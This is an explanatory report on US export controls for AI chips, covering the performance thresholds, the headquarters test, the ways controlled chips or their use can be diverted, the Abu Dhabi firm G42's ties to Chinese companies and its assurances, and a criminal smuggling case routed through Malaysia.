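# Chip diversion and end-use verification for AI firms with ties to sanctioned Chinese companies

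## Which chips are controlled, and what counts as diversion?

Chip diversion means passing an export-controlled AI chip, or the use of one, to a person, place or purpose that the exporting government did not authorize. End-use verification means trying to find out whether that has happened, by vetting a buyer before shipment, inspecting the site afterwards or checking a chip's location by technical means. Both are mainly American concerns, because American companies design most of the world's best AI chips and the US government wants to keep those chips away from the Chinese military. The difficult buyers are often from outside China. Some of the largest foreign orders come from AI firms in countries that cooperate closely with Washington on security, and a few of those firms have also done business with Chinese companies under US sanctions. The best-documented example is G42, a technology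 group in Abu Dhabi.

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known examples. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips working together, so a single diverted chip matters much less than a diverted shipment of ten thousand.

### Why the chips need a license

The controls date from October 7, 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the reasons for them. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The other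 uses it named were calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, collecting and analyzing intelligence, and mass surveillance of Chinese citizens.

A year later, in a second rule with the same main title, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency added a point about AI models themselves. A model trained on the chips can help its owner design and use better weapons, so the danger does not depend on a chip sitting inside a military computer. The most recent statement of purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds cyber-espionage, cyberattacks meant to disrupt, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. (Readers who look up that rule will find "Super Intelligence" wherever the older ones had "artificial intelligence". An executive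 order changed the term.)

These are BIS's own reasons for its rules. The cases it cited in 2022 were mostly about supercomputing. Of 28 Chinese organizations already under restrictions, BIS believed four were involved with supercomputers used for nuclear explosive work, and it linked five more to very large computers and military users. For AI, BIS relied more on what the technology can do than on specific incidents.

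BIS controls chips by type and destination country, regardless of who the customer claims to be, rather than barring sales only to the Chinese military. Its reason is military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the defense sector. BIS argued in 2022 that this policy makes it harder to tell which goods are for a forbidden use, and so weakens any control that depends on the seller knowing the end use.

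The controls also have a commercial aim. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes them as an effort to keep the American lead in chips and computing as well as to slow China's military progress. According to the report, people disagree about whether the controls serve that aim. Some want freer sales so that Chinese firms keep depending on American suppliers, while others think freer sales would fill the gap in advanced chips that holds China back.

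### Exports, reexports and transfers

BIS controls chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which a license authorizes a particular transaction. Three kinds of transaction can require one. Sending a server from California to Dubai is an export, and sending it on from Dubai to Malaysia is a reexport. If the server stays in the Emirates but goes to a different company, or the same company changes its end use, that is an in-country transfer. The 2022 rule required licenses for exports and reexports of the chips to China and for transfers within China.

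US export controls cover Nvidia's advanced chips even though most of them are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule makes certain goods produced abroad with US technology, software or equipment subject to the EAR. A GPU made in Taiwan therefore stays under US jurisdiction when it is shipped to Abu Dhabi, and when it is later resold.

BIS reviews some license applications with a presumption of denial, some with a presumption of approval, and the rest case by case. In the 2023 rule, it extended the license requirement beyond China to dozens of countries, including the UAE, out of concern that buyers in those countries would pass chips on to China. Applications for most of these countries had a presumption of approval, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

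### How BIS measures a chip

Since 2023 the main yardstick has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is more than three times the threshold of 4,800 for the strictest category of control.

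Multiplying by bit length prevents a manufacturer from choosing the precision that gives the most favorable figure. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed, so the result is about 15,800 at either length (1,979 × 8 for 8-bit). If the results differ, the highest one counts. The calculation excludes the doubled speeds that data sheets often advertise for "sparse" operations, in which the chip skips zeros.

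| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | half |
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | just above |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 7.5 times |

A second measure, performance density, covers small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. It is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density reaches 5.92. The H100, at 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19.

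BIS adopted these measures because the first ones had not worked. The 2022 threshold depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. After the 2023 rule covered both chips, Nvidia released the H20. A second, lower category of control begins at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of that size, and the H20's TPP is about thirty points below that.

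TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The H20 has fast memory, though it is slow for training. BIS began requiring a license for it in 2025 anyway, and then approved sales to China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter meets a set of conditions. One condition limits total shipments of the product to China to half of what US customers have received. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the B200 does not. The H200 is therefore controlled but not banned, so a Chinese company may lawfully receive one under a license, while one that arrives without a license is still contraband.

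### The headquarters test

Since November 17, 2023, advanced chips have needed a license, wherever they are going, if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 is the EAR's group of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, and for these purposes China includes Hong Kong. The headquarters test covers a Chinese company that opens an office abroad and orders chips from there, which a rule based only on the delivery address would not.

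Suppose two companies in Singapore each order a thousand H100s. One is a subsidiary of a cloud provider in Shenzhen. Its staff, data center and registration are all Singaporean, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the order needs a license, and BIS applies a presumption of denial. This would still be true if a Cayman Islands holding company sat between the subsidiary and its parent. The other company is owned by Singaporeans and headquartered in Singapore, but gets 90% of its revenue from customers in China. The headquarters test does not cover it, because the test depends on where the recipient and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not on where the recipient's revenue comes from.

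Some controls still apply to the second company. The test covers chips "for" a company with Chinese headquarters, so a seller who knows that the Singaporean firm is only a front needs a license. Since November 19, 2026, chips for Singapore have needed a license anyway, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS applied the same requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A separate limit in the same rule concerns data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

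G42 is like the second company. It is headquartered in Abu Dhabi and has no Chinese parent, so the test does not apply to it, however many Chinese partners it has had. Its chips have needed licenses because it is in the United Arab Emirates.

For about a year, exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025, BIS had made the test for the most powerful chips part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025, the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not say plainly whether the older headquarters requirement remained in force. Some exporters could read the announcement as a general relaxation, and a legal note on Mondaq described "industry-wide confusion" and a risk of accidental violations.

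On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Non-enforcement had only ever applied to chips that were not for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau. On June 17, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that this included computers and other equipment containing the chips.

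The guidance was less strict about chips already in place. "Until further notice", genuine data-center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing or servicing them. BIS also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations. BIS did not say how many chips had gone to Chinese subsidiaries abroad during the year of uncertainty.

The headquarters test is separate from the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers to be involved in, or at risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exports of specified items to these parties need a license, which BIS usually refuses. A listed company's subsidiary does not automatically share its status. BIS wrote a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates, but has suspended it until January 10,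 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). For advanced chips, the headquarters test still covers many unlisted subsidiaries with Chinese parents.

### Four kinds of diversion

Suppose a buyer in the Gulf has passed every test and is running its licensed chips in its data center. A barred user, such as a Chinese military laboratory, could still benefit from them in four ways.

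In one form of diversion, the buyer, a thief or a dishonest employee ships the chips to China, perhaps through another country. This is what most people mean by chip smuggling, and it is plainly a reexport without a license. It leaves physical evidence, because the racks that held the chips are empty or hold something else.

Remote use requires no shipment, because the barred party rents computing time and runs its programs over a network while every chip stays at its licensed location. For a long time this was mostly lawful. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing cloud computing power was not subject to the EAR. An export meant moving goods, software or technology across a border, and a customer who only sends in data and receives results takes none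 of the hardware. The November 2026 rule narrows that position but does not abolish it. Some of what policy writers call diversion therefore broke no rule at the time, though the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of past arrangements.

A buyer can also use the chips for a barred purpose itself, without moving them or giving an outsider access. For example, its engineers could train a model on its own premises to identify ships in satellite images for a Chinese naval institute. The EAR restrict certain end uses, and a change of end use can count as an in-country transfer, but an official would have to learn what the computation was for. BIS has another sanction, the Entity List. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls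 for AI Chips*, foreign parties that train models for Chinese companies may be added to it if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, "even where no export violation occurs".

Finally, the buyer can pass on what it made or learned with the chips. The most valuable product is usually a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs. They are a computer file, so they can be copied and sent without a physical shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but BIS never enforced it and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed the category in November 2026. Know-how is even harder to control, because the chip rules restrict technology for designing and producing chips, while a data-center customer learns how to run a large cluster and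 train a model on it. It is debatable whether these transfers count as diversion, since neither the chip nor its use reaches the barred party. A firm that publishes its weights for anyone to download also makes them available to the Chinese military, and few people would call that diversion. But there is a practical case for including private transfers if the aim is to deny an army the benefit of the chips, because a finished model may be more useful to it than the hardware.

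A promise not to resell chips covers only some transfers of the chips themselves. A buyer could lend them to an affiliate without breaking the promise. It could also rent out time on them, train a model for a barred customer or hand over a model's weights. In those three cases, an inspector could find every chip in the buyer's rack even though a barred user had got most of what it wanted.

BIS now requires more than that from Chinese buyers. An application qualifies for the case-by-case review introduced in January 2026 only if the recipient screens its customers rigorously and prevents unauthorized remote access, and the application lists remote users from eight places, including China and Russia. The wording of assurances also matters for a partner-state firm with Chinese ties, because a pledge about where the chips will stay does not specify who may use them, for what purpose, or who receives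 the results.

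## What ties did G42 have to Chinese firms, and what did it promise?

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company with businesses in AI, cloud computing, biotechnology and satellite mapping. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan founded it in 2018 and chairs its board. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, so American officials who negotiate with G42 are in effect negotiating with the Emirati government.

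Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 through Royal Group, a private investment firm that Bloomberg (2024) identified as its parent. The other known investors are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and, since 2024, Microsoft. Royal Group also owns most of International Holding Co. (IHC), the largest listed conglomerate in the UAE. In 2024 IHC disclosed that it had acquired a controlling stake in G42, but a spokesperson then told Bloomberg that the deal had fallen through. The deal would have changed little, since Sheikh Tahnoon controls both companies.

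G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, studied in the United States and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a software company in Virginia. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. DarkMatter employed former US intelligence staff and helped the Emirati authorities spy on activists, journalists and foreign rivals. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that G42 grew out of DarkMatter, according to *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American...*, a summary by the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva.

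### Business with Chinese companies

In November 2023, US officials told the New York Times that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, supplied G42's technology infrastructure, according to Fortune (2023). The officials were already pressing G42 to end the relationship. Xiao's dealings with Huawei began before G42 existed. Also in November 2023, the magazine The Wire China reported that Pegasus had agreed with Huawei in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

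G42's other large Chinese partners were in health. In 2020 it announced a Covid detection laboratory with BGI, a Chinese genomics group, and ran a vaccine trial with the drug company Sinopharm. G42 and Sinopharm then formed a joint venture to make the vaccine for the Middle East. BIS added three BGI units to the Entity List in March 2023, saying their genetic data could help the Chinese government with surveillance.

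The Wire China also found two G42 subsidiaries in China, both run by Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI firm that the US government sanctioned in 2019 over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. G42 had been buying stakes in Chinese companies since 2019, starting with the 3D-printing firm HeyGears, where Xiao was vice chairman, and the online retailer Jollychic. Its $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, had a Shanghai office headed by a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com. In 2023 the fund took a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and invested in a JD.com subsidiary.

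G42 was also connected to a Chinese firm through ToTok, a messaging app that G42 and Xiao helped create. ToTok's executives said the app ran on technology from Beijing Yeecall, which two former Huawei executives had founded. The New York Times found that the Emirati government used ToTok to spy on millions of phones.

Company registers, press releases and investment databases document most of these ties, so they are not seriously in doubt. Most are ordinary commercial relationships, and many began before the chip controls started in October 2022. None of the records shows G42 giving a Chinese company an American chip or computing time on one. They do show an opportunity for access, because a supplier that installs and maintains a data center's equipment has people and software inside the data center.

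### The chairman's letter

On January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her department to investigate G42. Only Gallagher signed the letter, which the committee released on January 9 (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). His main allegation was that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned entities. He gave no example of a contract, payment or transfer involving the military or intelligence services.

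Gallagher wrote that Xiao ran or had links to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that develop dual-use technology and support military-civil fusion and human rights abuses. He cited "documents reviewed by the Committee" but did not reproduce them. His example was Pegasus, and he relied on The Wire China for the detail that Xiao was executive director of its Beijing subsidiary. He also called DarkMatter a corporate affiliate of G42 that makes spyware, and noted that the State Department had fined American former employees of the company for breaking arms-export law. He wrote of DarkMatter in the present tense, although the Wall Street Journal reported that it had closed in 2019.

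The letter then describes G42's "active relationships" with Huawei and BGI. Gallagher's evidence was press coverage, including the New York Times report of November 2023 and a 2020 Associated Press article about a US warning to Nevada not to use Chinese Covid tests supplied from the UAE. He warned that BGI could use G42's computing to analyze the genetic data it had collected, and that Huawei could get advanced hardware or cloud services through G42. Remote use through the cloud was mostly lawful at the time.

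Two further allegations concern research. In June 2023 G42 signed a partnership with Petuum, an AI company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University and whose first investors included the Chinese company Tencent. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, and Xiao both held leadership posts at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. That university worked with Chinese universities that were under US export restrictions. Gallagher asked BIS to find out whether these connections were a channel for "illicit technology transfer", but he did not say that any had taken place.

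He also named Song-Chun Zhu, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked there on research funded by the US Defense Department while taking part in a Chinese talent-recruitment program. Zhu later set up a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, and he had done joint research with a G42 subsidiary, the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The web summary by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses an unnamed scientist of stealing millions of dollars' worth of military-funded research, but the letter itself does not accuse anyone of theft.

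Gallagher asked Commerce to examine whether G42 and 13 other companies belonged on the Entity List. He gave no reason for including most of the 13, though The Wire China's article supplies some.

| Company | Grounds in the letter | Findings of The Wire China |
|---|---|---|
| G42 Shanghai Investment | None | Chinese subsidiary of G42 |
| Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology | None | Chinese subsidiary of G42; its general manager also held a post at Pegasus's Beijing unit |
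| Pegasus Technology (Beijing) | Xiao is executive director | Same; activities unclear |
| Guangzhou HeyGears Technology | None | 3D-printing firm; G42 invested in 2019, Xiao is vice chairman |
| Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology | None | Supplied technology for ToTok |
| Presight AI | None | G42 company; cooperation agreement with the Singapore arm of a Chinese firm, Tongdun |
| Hayat Biotech | None | G42's healthcare arm |
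| Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence | Joint research with Song-Chun Zhu | Not covered |
| Five DarkMatter companies, in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu | DarkMatter makes spyware and is a G42 affiliate; nothing on the five individually | Not covered |

The letter had a weak basis for calling HeyGears and Yeecall part of G42, which had invested in one and used the other's technology. The letter would have been stronger if it had separated the companies G42 controlled from those G42 only dealt with.

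Gallagher wanted a detailed explanation by February 2 for any company that Commerce decided not to list. Commerce did not list G42. Whether it should have is a separate dispute, as much about the effects of blacklisting a partner country's main AI company as about the evidence.

### G42's denial

G42 responded on January 11 in a statement quoted in *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties* (Cabral, 2024). The company "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections" to the Chinese government and the Chinese military industry. It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese entities, but said that "such engagements are standard practice among global technology companies" and that it complied with all applicable laws.

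G42's reply left much of Gallagher's letter undisputed. The company did not deny that it had bought equipment from Huawei or worked with BGI, and Gallagher had not accused it of a specific illegal export. The two sides disagreed about how to interpret the partnerships.

G42 said in the statement that its strategy in advanced technologies since 2022 had been to side with its American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies". This is hard to reconcile with 42XFund's investment in ByteDance in 2023 and the Huawei equipment still in G42's systems at the end of that year. The company could answer that a minority shareholding is not an engagement in advanced technology and that replacing old equipment takes time, but the strategy would then have allowed a good deal of Chinese business to continue.

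### The private deal of 2023

By the time Gallagher wrote, G42 had already reached an agreement with the Biden administration. According to Nasha Niva's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi in the spring of 2023 that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June the sheikh came to the United States, where officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had cut ties with its Chinese partners. He agreed to the demands.

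Bloomberg also reported a secret deal in 2023, under which G42 would turn away from China, but said it was unclear exactly what the company had promised to do with its Chinese assets. Neither government has published the terms or an audit, so outsiders have to reconstruct the promises from later statements by G42, Microsoft and various officials.

In December 2023, Xiao said publicly that G42 had chosen to use American hardware suppliers. He told the Financial Times, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, that "we cannot work with both sides."

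### Selling the Chinese investments

In February 2024, 42XFund said that it had "divested" from all its holdings in China, according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. The fund would not discuss individual deals, but two people with knowledge of the sales told the newspaper that it had sold its ByteDance shares. On February 10, Gallagher said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*.

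Five months later, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of the fund and planned to hire a small team. A G42 subsidiary had managed it until then, according to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter. Lunate is a unit of IHC, and G42's parent, Royal Group, owns most of IHC. Sheikh Tahnoon therefore remained at the top of the manager's ownership chain after the change.

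The two reports are not fully consistent. If 42XFund had sold all its Chinese shares in February, Lunate should have had none to manage in July, but Bloomberg described the fund as having stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. G42 may have counted the transfer of the whole fund as a divestment, or it may have sold some shares and transferred others. No public document shows what happened, and G42, Lunate and the UAE government all declined to comment or did not respond.

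At most, the promise stopped G42 itself from owning shares in Chinese companies. Outsiders could not check even that, because G42 and the fund are private companies. Commerce could ask G42 for its accounts, but the people who could say where the shares had gone worked for a sister company that had made no known promise. A later report by Senate Banking Democrats, *American National Security for Sale*, says that G42 reportedly tried to "obfuscate" its Chinese ties through the move. Bloomberg reported only that the move raised questions about the spirit of the deal.

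G42's Chinese investments probably mattered less than the attention they received would suggest. A $100 million holding in ByteDance, a company then worth more than $200 billion, gave G42 no control and hardly any influence. Selling it removed a financial reason to please Chinese partners, though the same family still had that reason if Lunate kept the shares. The sale did not make it harder for a Chinese company to rent computing time in Abu Dhabi.

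### Removing Huawei's equipment

The hardware pledge was more useful to Washington because inspectors can see whether Huawei servers are still in place. G42 got rid of $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, according to the Wall Street Journal report. In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called Microsoft's partnership with G42 a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out, Fortune (2024) reported.

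The CIA helped check whether G42 was keeping its commitments. Estevez had gone back to Abu Dhabi and concluded that it was, but others in the administration doubted it. The agency sent John Gannon, a veteran officer, to run its Abu Dhabi station under diplomatic cover. He examined G42's management, technology partners and security practices, and Xiao promised that Americans could visit the data centers and talk to employees. Over more than six months, Gannon also told the Emiratis what Washington needed to see before G42 could have American technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* describes this change in his role as gradual.

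This gave the US government much better access than a letter of assurance would have. When intelligence contradicted something Xiao had promised, Gannon told Xiao or the Emirati authorities informally, and the problem soon disappeared. G42 may have fixed each problem, but it may also have learned which of its dealings the CIA could see. Someone who helps a company pass an assessment is also badly placed to judge it. The National Security Council was divided over the result, and supporters of cooperation there distrusted the CIA analysts' assessments and called Gannon for his personal opinion.

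The pledge Xiao announced covered only the equipment G42 buys, so even a complete removal would have had a narrow effect. A company with no Huawei hardware can still send software to Huawei, sell it computing time through an intermediary or train a model for it. The pledge also did not bind the Emirati state. In July 2024 the chairmen of two House committees pointed out that the UAE's president had just visited China and described AI as an area for closer cooperation, and Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China.

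### The agreement with Microsoft

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement".

The agreement's name is misleading because its parties are Microsoft and G42. The companies drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, and each had to give security assurances to its own government, but neither government signed it. The two states had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology, according to Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Smith described the Commerce Department's part as "informal", and added that it was clear whether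 Raimondo approved of something.

The companies have not published the text. In a post of November 2025, Microsoft listed its subjects as cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and "know your customer" checks, which means finding out who a client really is. Microsoft executives gave Reuters more detail in May 2024:

- G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models.
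- G42 would comply with US regulations as they changed.
- Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on Emirati courts and could seize assets in many countries.

The penalties made this the most enforceable of G42's promises. But the company responsible for enforcing it was Microsoft, which had just paid $1.5 billion for a stake in G42 and was selling it cloud services. Microsoft would lose money and an important partner if it declared a breach, but Commerce could refuse it export licenses for the whole region if it was too lenient. It is unclear which concern would prevail in a doubtful case. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system on industry auditing standards, but it has not published an audit.

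In 2024, G42 could not let a Chinese company train a model on Microsoft's technology without breaking the agreement. The executives did not mention a ban on running a finished model for such a company. They also spoke only of Microsoft's technology, but G42 was training some of its own models, including the Arabic-English model Jais, in American data centers on machines from the chip company Cerebras. A promise to obey US export rules would not have stopped G42 from giving the weights of such a model to a Chinese partner, because no rule then restricted the export of AI models.

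A second phase of Microsoft's deal could send advanced chips and the weights of leading American models to the UAE. Smith acknowledged that nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a computer was using them, and he thought promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data center with its own restrictions on who could enter.

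Congress had trouble checking any of this. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that lawmakers had received no comprehensive briefing. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses while drafting the agreement, and had changed it in response. On July 11, McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, asked for a classified briefing and a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to NSA on Microsoft's Billion Dollar Partnership with UAE Firm G42* (2024).

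Staff of Moolenaar's committee were due to meet G42 in the UAE a few days later, but the meetings did not happen. A committee spokesperson told Reuters that the UAE's ambassador had "personally intervened" to stop the meetings and had cited the July 11 letter. The embassy blamed a "miscommunication" and said it had learned of the trip only shortly before. Whichever version is right, congressional staff could not inspect G42 without Emirati consent.

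The first chips came under a separate export license, which Commerce approved in September 2024 for a data center in the UAE that Microsoft, not G42, would operate. The license's conditions became public through Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which relied on unnamed sources. Microsoft had to deny access to personnel from Country Group D:5 countries, anyone on the Entity List and people under Treasury sanctions. It also had to exclude people physically in China and staff of any organization headquartered there. Because the restriction covered people in China, it presumably applied to remote access as well as physical entry. The license also prohibited training models for people from D:5 countries.

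These conditions were tighter than the reported terms of the assurance agreement, and the US government could enforce them against an American company under export-control law. They did not cover an Emirati or other foreign customer that bought computing time lawfully and passed the results to China. Microsoft later said it had accumulated chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 A100s under Biden-era licenses, or about 6,800 H100s by TPP. G42 did not get approval to buy such chips directly until November 2025.

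### Reports that G42 technology reached Huawei and the Chinese military

The most serious allegation became public in October 2025. *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025), a Financial Times article, reported that US spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 about technology passing from G42 to China. The agencies believed China had used the technology to extend the range of air-to-air missiles, which would give Chinese fighter jets an advantage over American ones.

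Every part of this account rests on unnamed people, and fewer of them support the details than the central claim.

| Claim | Sources in the article |
|---|---|
| G42 technology went to China and helped to upgrade long-range air-to-air missiles | Six people familiar with the intelligence |
| The technology went to Huawei | Two of the six |
| The missiles were the PL-15 and PL-17 | One of those two, and one other person |
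| The technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight | Two people |

Six other people said the intelligence arrived while the agencies were seeing broader signs that the UAE was moving closer to China. The information alarmed many officials, though a few were more cautious. Officials disagreed about whether G42 had known what the technology was for, and the newspaper could not establish whether it had. William Burns, then the CIA director, declined to comment.

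G42 rejected what it called "false and defamatory allegations" from sources whose motives it questioned. It also said that the idea of its leaking technology to Huawei "while Huawei was a supplier to G42 is factually baseless". This confirms that Huawei was a supplier, but it is not a persuasive argument, because customers often give their suppliers software and technical information. Huawei called the claim "entirely untrue" and denied that any G42 technology had been put to such a use.

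Six sources are a respectable number for a newspaper report about secret intelligence, but they may all have read the same few intelligence reports. If so, their agreement shows that the reports existed but adds little evidence that they were right. The best-supported conclusion is that US agencies held this intelligence in 2022 and many officials took it seriously, but it remains unproven that G42 software is in Chinese missiles.

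The account, if correct, describes a transfer of software or know-how, not chip smuggling, and Sevastopulo found no evidence that it would have broken any law. The reported transfer dates from 2022 or earlier, before Xiao's pledge and the agreement with Microsoft, so it cannot show that G42 broke either promise. It is more relevant to whether the promises covered the right things, because a commitment to remove Huawei's servers would not have prevented G42 from sending Huawei software or know-how.

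Later accounts go beyond what the Financial Times reported. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* states as fact that G42 provided the technology. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the transfer included "components", while the Financial Times mentioned only software. Senate Banking Democrats cited the Financial Times when they wrote that intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology", but the article does not say that the technology was American. Its origin matters legally because the EAR would not ordinarily cover software that G42 had written in Abu Dhabi without controlled American content.

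In February 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate chip sales to the UAE. Their request referred to earlier concerns in the intelligence community about G42's ties to Huawei and to China's military and intelligence services, citing a July 11, 2024, Reuters article about lawmakers' worries over the Microsoft deal (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Those lawmakers, McCaul and Moolenaar, had written to the White House to ask for an intelligence assessment because they did not have one.

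## How do controlled chips get shipped to China?

The intelligence reports about G42 concerned software and know-how. The best evidence of chips reaching China comes from American criminal cases, many of them against small, obscure companies. These cases also provide the most detailed public record of how a chip gets from an ordinary sale to a barred user. Prosecutors do not accuse G42 in any of the cases described here, and none of the transit points they name is in the UAE.

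Criminal complaints and indictments are accusations. A complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement, and an indictment comes from a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence because the defendant admits the offense.

### One shipment through Kuala Lumpur

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a computer equipment reseller near Los Angeles. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them. An AI server usually holds eight GPUs, so the shipment may have contained about 216, at roughly $35,000 per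 GPU, including its share of the rest of the server.

Prosecutors have not named the manufacturer of the servers, but the usual supply chain is well known. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centers, cloud companies and resellers such as EarthMade. Each company knows its own customer but little about what happens to the chips after the sale.

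| Party | What it knows | What it has to declare or obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Which manufacturer bought the chips | Details of its own exports only |
| Server manufacturer | Its customer, and the end user that the customer names | Details of its own exports only |
| Reseller (EarthMade) | Who pays, and where the customer wants the goods | The goods, their value, the recipient, the destination and any license |
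| Recipient in Malaysia | Where the servers go next | A BIS license before sending them to China |
| Buyer in China | The real use | Nothing to the US government, if its name stays off the papers |

Prosecutors allege that Lui and others submitted false documents naming acceptable end users and destinations. Most companies in Malaysia could receive advanced chips without a license at the time, so a customs officer in Los Angeles who believed the documents would have found nothing wrong. If Lui knew the servers were going on to China, the shipment needed a license to leave California. If he did not, the violation began when someone reexported the servers from Malaysia.

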